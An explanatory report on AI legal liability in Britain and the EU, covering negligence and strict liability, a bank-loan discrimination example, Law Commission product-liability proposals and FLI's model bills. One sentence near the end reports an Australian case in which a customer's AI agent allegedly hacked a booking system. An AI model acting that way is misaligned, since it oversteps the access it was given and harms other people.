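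Reynolds's concern is plausible, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models and Britain is a fairly small market. But developers also have reasons to stay. The EU has imposed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed the accompanying code of practice. Britain has less bargaining power than the EU, so it might find similar requirements easier to adopt than stricter ones of its own. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, argued that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

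Others wanted to go further than Reynolds, though they did not necessarily agree on a law. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for testing before release to become the norm. On the same programme as Reynolds, Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic and a co-founder of FLI, said that AI training should pause, much as FLI had demanded in March 2023. The government normally replies to select committee reports within two months, so its formal answer to the MPs' proposals is due in January 2027.

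## How did the government answer calls for legal liability?

In February 2024 the government accepted that the law did not hold developers of the most capable models properly responsible, but it did not change liability law. The closest thing to a reform by December 2026 was a proposal to treat AI systems as products, made by the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales.

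FLI wanted legal liability as well as binding rules. A regulator with powers over audits or licences can keep a dangerous model off the market, while a court usually acts after a model has harmed someone, by ordering the developer to pay compensation. The prospect of paying still gives companies a reason to take care beforehand, and it leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, which knows the model best.

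That incentive is limited because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. A disaster costing ten times its assets is no worse for its shareholders than one that just bankrupts it. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls this the "judgment proof problem". It proposes that frontier AI companies jointly cover whatever damages one of them cannot pay, much as American insurers do through state guaranty associations.

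### The bank loan under two kinds of liability

In the loan case, a pattern in an American company's model lowers the credit scores of one ethnic group. A rejected applicant's best claim is against the bank. Under the Equality Act, the bank has to justify using the scores if they put the group at a particular disadvantage, and the applicant does not have to show that the bank was careless.

A claim against the American developer would probably be in negligence, the main form of fault-based liability in English law. The applicant would have to prove:

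- that the developer owed a duty of care to people it had never dealt with;
- that it did less than a careful developer would have done, for example by failing to test for bias;
- that this failure lowered the score, rather than the British software firm's changes or the applicant's own finances;
- that the result was a kind of loss for which courts award damages.

The company holds the evidence about testing, and there is no settled standard for how much testing is enough. The developer could also argue that it had followed industry practice. The claim might fail on the type of loss alone, because English courts rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial loss.

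Under strict liability, the applicant would not have to prove a duty of care or a failure to meet it. The developer would pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. But the applicant would still have to show a loss that the law recognises and prove that the model caused it, which might require an expert to compare the original model with the version the British firm adapted.

Britain already has strict liability for defective products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Law Commission's *Product liability* explains that the act lets consumers claim for personal injury and certain property damage without proving fault, though they must still prove a defect. An unfair credit score is neither personal injury nor property damage, so extending the act to software would not be enough to help the applicant.

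### What FLI proposed to the EU

In 2023, FLI made its fullest argument about liability to the EU, not the UK. *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 28 November 2023) responded to the European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive. It shows what FLI meant by liability that year, but not what it would have asked Parliament to enact.

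The Commission's proposal kept fault as the basis for claims but tried to make claims easier to prove. Courts could order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a developer had breached a duty of care, a court could presume that the breach had led to the harmful output, unless the developer showed otherwise. Fernandez thought this gave too little help to people harmed by general-purpose systems, and recommended strict liability for systems trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). That threshold was low enough to include Meta's Llama 2.

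Part of the argument for strict liability was that evidence is hard to get. Victims cannot see how a developer built its model, and even machine-learning experts struggle to explain why a large model produced a particular output. Strict liability would also spare judges from having to decide how much care was enough before the industry had agreed on a standard.

Fernandez also argued that fault-based liability does too little to discourage activities that stay dangerous however carefully they are done. A developer that takes due care pays nothing for the remaining risk, so it has no financial reason to do less of the activity. Fernandez cited a report that used driving as a comparison, since most jurisdictions make drivers strictly liable. In Britain, however, an injured pedestrian generally has to prove that the driver was negligent, so FLI would have had to persuade Parliament to treat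 AI developers more strictly than motorists.

Fernandez also examined the contract terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five offered their services "as is" and excluded liability for most types of damages. Four limited what they would pay to $200 or less, or to the price the user had paid. Smaller European companies that built products on these models could therefore face claims over faults they could not find. FLI wanted to ban such limits and make everyone in the supply chain jointly liable when a general-purpose system caused damage. In the loan case, an applicant could then recover the full amount from the bank, and the bank could pursue the American developer.

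FLI accepted fault-based liability for high-risk systems built for one purpose, such as the British firm's scoring software, but wanted to reverse the burden of proof. The provider would have to show that it had taken the required care or that its system had not caused the damage. The executive summary, *FLI AI Liability Directive* (Fernandez, 2023), recommends this reversal for all high-risk systems built for one purpose, but the full paper's formal recommendation limits it to cases where the provider had broken the EU AI Act's safety requirements.

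FLI also wanted compensation for harms that are hard to value in money, including discrimination. Fernandez gave the example of a biased credit-scoring system, whose victims might be able to claim under the Commission's proposal in one member state but not in another. This recommendation could matter more to rejected applicants than strict liability, because without it they might have no loss that a court would compensate.

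### What respondents wanted, and what ministers decided

The white paper consultation asked whether people harmed by AI had adequate ways to challenge a decision or obtain redress. The UK Government reported that over half of those who answered said no. People often cannot tell that an organisation has used AI on them, and suing is expensive.

Respondents disagreed on a remedy. Many wanted the government to clarify existing rights and responsibilities, often through regulators' guidance. Others suggested new statutory requirements or a central body to handle complaints. People at the roundtables on public trust strongly supported an AI ombudsman, which they expected to receive many small complaints. For claims too small to justify hiring a lawyer, an ombudsman would probably be more useful than any change to liability rules.

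Views on legal responsibility were also less clear than the government's summary suggests. According to the summary, a majority disagreed that applying the principles through existing law would allocate responsibility fairly and effectively. In the detailed annex, the government reports only that most respondents "either disagreed or neither agreed nor disagreed", so those who disagreed may have been a minority. Just under a third wanted the government to clarify liability for AI, and about a quarter of those who suggested improvements thought new legislation or regulatory powers would be necessary. Some thought foundation model developers were best placed to reduce the risks, while others argued that developers know too little about how customers will use their models.

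Officials illustrated the problem with a fictional accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool from a British company, which built the tool on a foreign foundation model. The tool discriminates against an applicant, who brings a claim. The law would commonly hold the accountancy firm responsible. It would hold the toolmaker responsible only in limited circumstances, such as when the toolmaker had agreed by contract to follow equality law. A negligence claim further up the chain would be possible in principle. The government titled the example "Liability as a barrier to AI adoption in the UK", which suggests that it was at least as worried about businesses avoiding AI as about people failing to get compensation.

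The UK Government concluded that there was "no easy answer" and promised to analyse the issue further, including whether civil or criminal liability law needed updating. Its "first step" towards allocating liability fairly was to consider binding requirements for the developers of highly capable general-purpose models. Such requirements would have set rules for developers but not necessarily let victims sue, because English courts allow claims for breach of a statutory duty only where Parliament intended them. Ministers then postponed the AI bill that might have contained the requirements.

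### Should open-source developers be liable?

FLI wanted the EU directive to cover open-source systems explicitly, whether or not their developers made money from them. It disagreed with the industry participants who had warned ministers against holding open-source developers responsible for unforeseeable uses of their code.

Fernandez started from much the same fact, that developers lose control of a model once they publish it. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw the model or block a user who misuses it. FLI saw this as a reason to make developers think harder before release. Fernandez also pointed out that "open source" has no agreed meaning in AI, so a company could use the label to escape liability and gain an advantage over competitors that kept control of their models.

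The argument is persuasive for a company like Meta, which can afford tests and lawyers and chooses how to release its models. It is weaker for a volunteer or small non-profit, who could face a claim far larger than their budget over something a stranger did with their model. FLI conceded that academic researchers might get a limited exemption if they kept their models secure and did not pass them on, but this exemption would not cover anyone who publishes a model for general use. Ministers said only that they would keep examining how open release affects liability.

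### British and European law since 2024

The directive that FLI wanted to strengthen never became law. The European Commission listed it for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme because it expected no agreement. The EU did adopt a new Product Liability Directive in late 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to implement it, according to Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime*. The draft that Fernandez examined treated software developers, including providers of AI systems, as manufacturers. It also let courts presume a defect when technical complexity made proof excessively difficult. It did not cover immaterial harm such as discrimination.

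The UK still uses product liability rules derived from the EU's 1985 directive. Ministers raised possible changes in a 2023 review of product safety, which Freshfields' *UK product liability reform* (2025) calls a "false start". The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 did not reform strict liability either, as Baker McKenzie (2026) noted.

On 31 July 2025, the Law Commission announced a review of product liability and published a discussion paper, *AI and the Law*. According to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*, the paper warned that autonomous systems could cause harm for which no person or company would be liable. *AI and the Law* also discussed whether AI systems should have legal personality. The Commission intended the paper to start a debate and identify areas for reform.

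The product liability review has gone further. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) described the 1987 act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. In October 2026 the commission provisionally proposed to:

- count software and AI systems as products, even when customers only download them;
- clarify who is liable after someone substantially modifies a product;
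- let courts presume a defect, unless the defendant disproves it, in cases with exceptional evidential difficulties;
- compensate people for psychiatric harm and for lost or corrupted data.

If the American model powered a medical chatbot that recommended a dangerous dose, an injured patient might be able to claim against the developer under these proposals without proving carelessness. If the British firm had substantially modified the model, the claim might be against that firm instead. The rejected loan applicants would gain little, because none of the main proposals covers discrimination or a purely financial loss. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027. The commission expects to publish its final recommendations late that year, and Parliament would then have to act on them.

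*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, addressed the applicants' problem more directly. The committee found that large developers had "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee's recommendations would put due diligence duties on developers as well as deployers. The white paper had also favoured placing responsibility on whoever could best reduce the risk, so the committee was asking ministers to act on a principle they already accepted.

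### FLI's narrower proposal of 2026

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) returned to strict liability with the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American state legislatures. It would make frontier AI developers strictly liable if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused more than $1 billion of property damage. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model had acted on its own. Companies that only use or adapt a model would generally be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to them.

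This is much narrower than what FLI asked of the EU. The computing threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times higher than in 2023, though part of that increase reflects the growth of the largest models. More importantly, strict liability would apply only to catastrophes. It would not cover the loan applicants, or the person in Australia who lost a place in a fitness class after another customer's AI agent allegedly hacked the booking system. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), which described that case, reported that people still disagreed over whether companies should be strictly liable for their agents or only when they fail to take reasonable precautions.

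The bill also partly addresses the objection about open source. Developers that release a model's weights would be liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release, and accredited universities would be exempt.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, compares frontier AI to blasting and toxic chemicals, which remain dangerous even with safeguards. It argues that strict liability would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. But it also says the possible losses are too large for any insurer to absorb. A developer might also be unable to pay for them, and the bill does not require developers to carry insurance or set money aside.

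FLI's companion proposal for less extreme harm, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), would make frontier models products under existing state law and would normally treat the developer as the manufacturer. Courts would decide whether a model was defective by looking at its safety protocols, means of human control and testing before release. The Law Commission has proposed something close to this for Britain, although it would include AI systems of any size.
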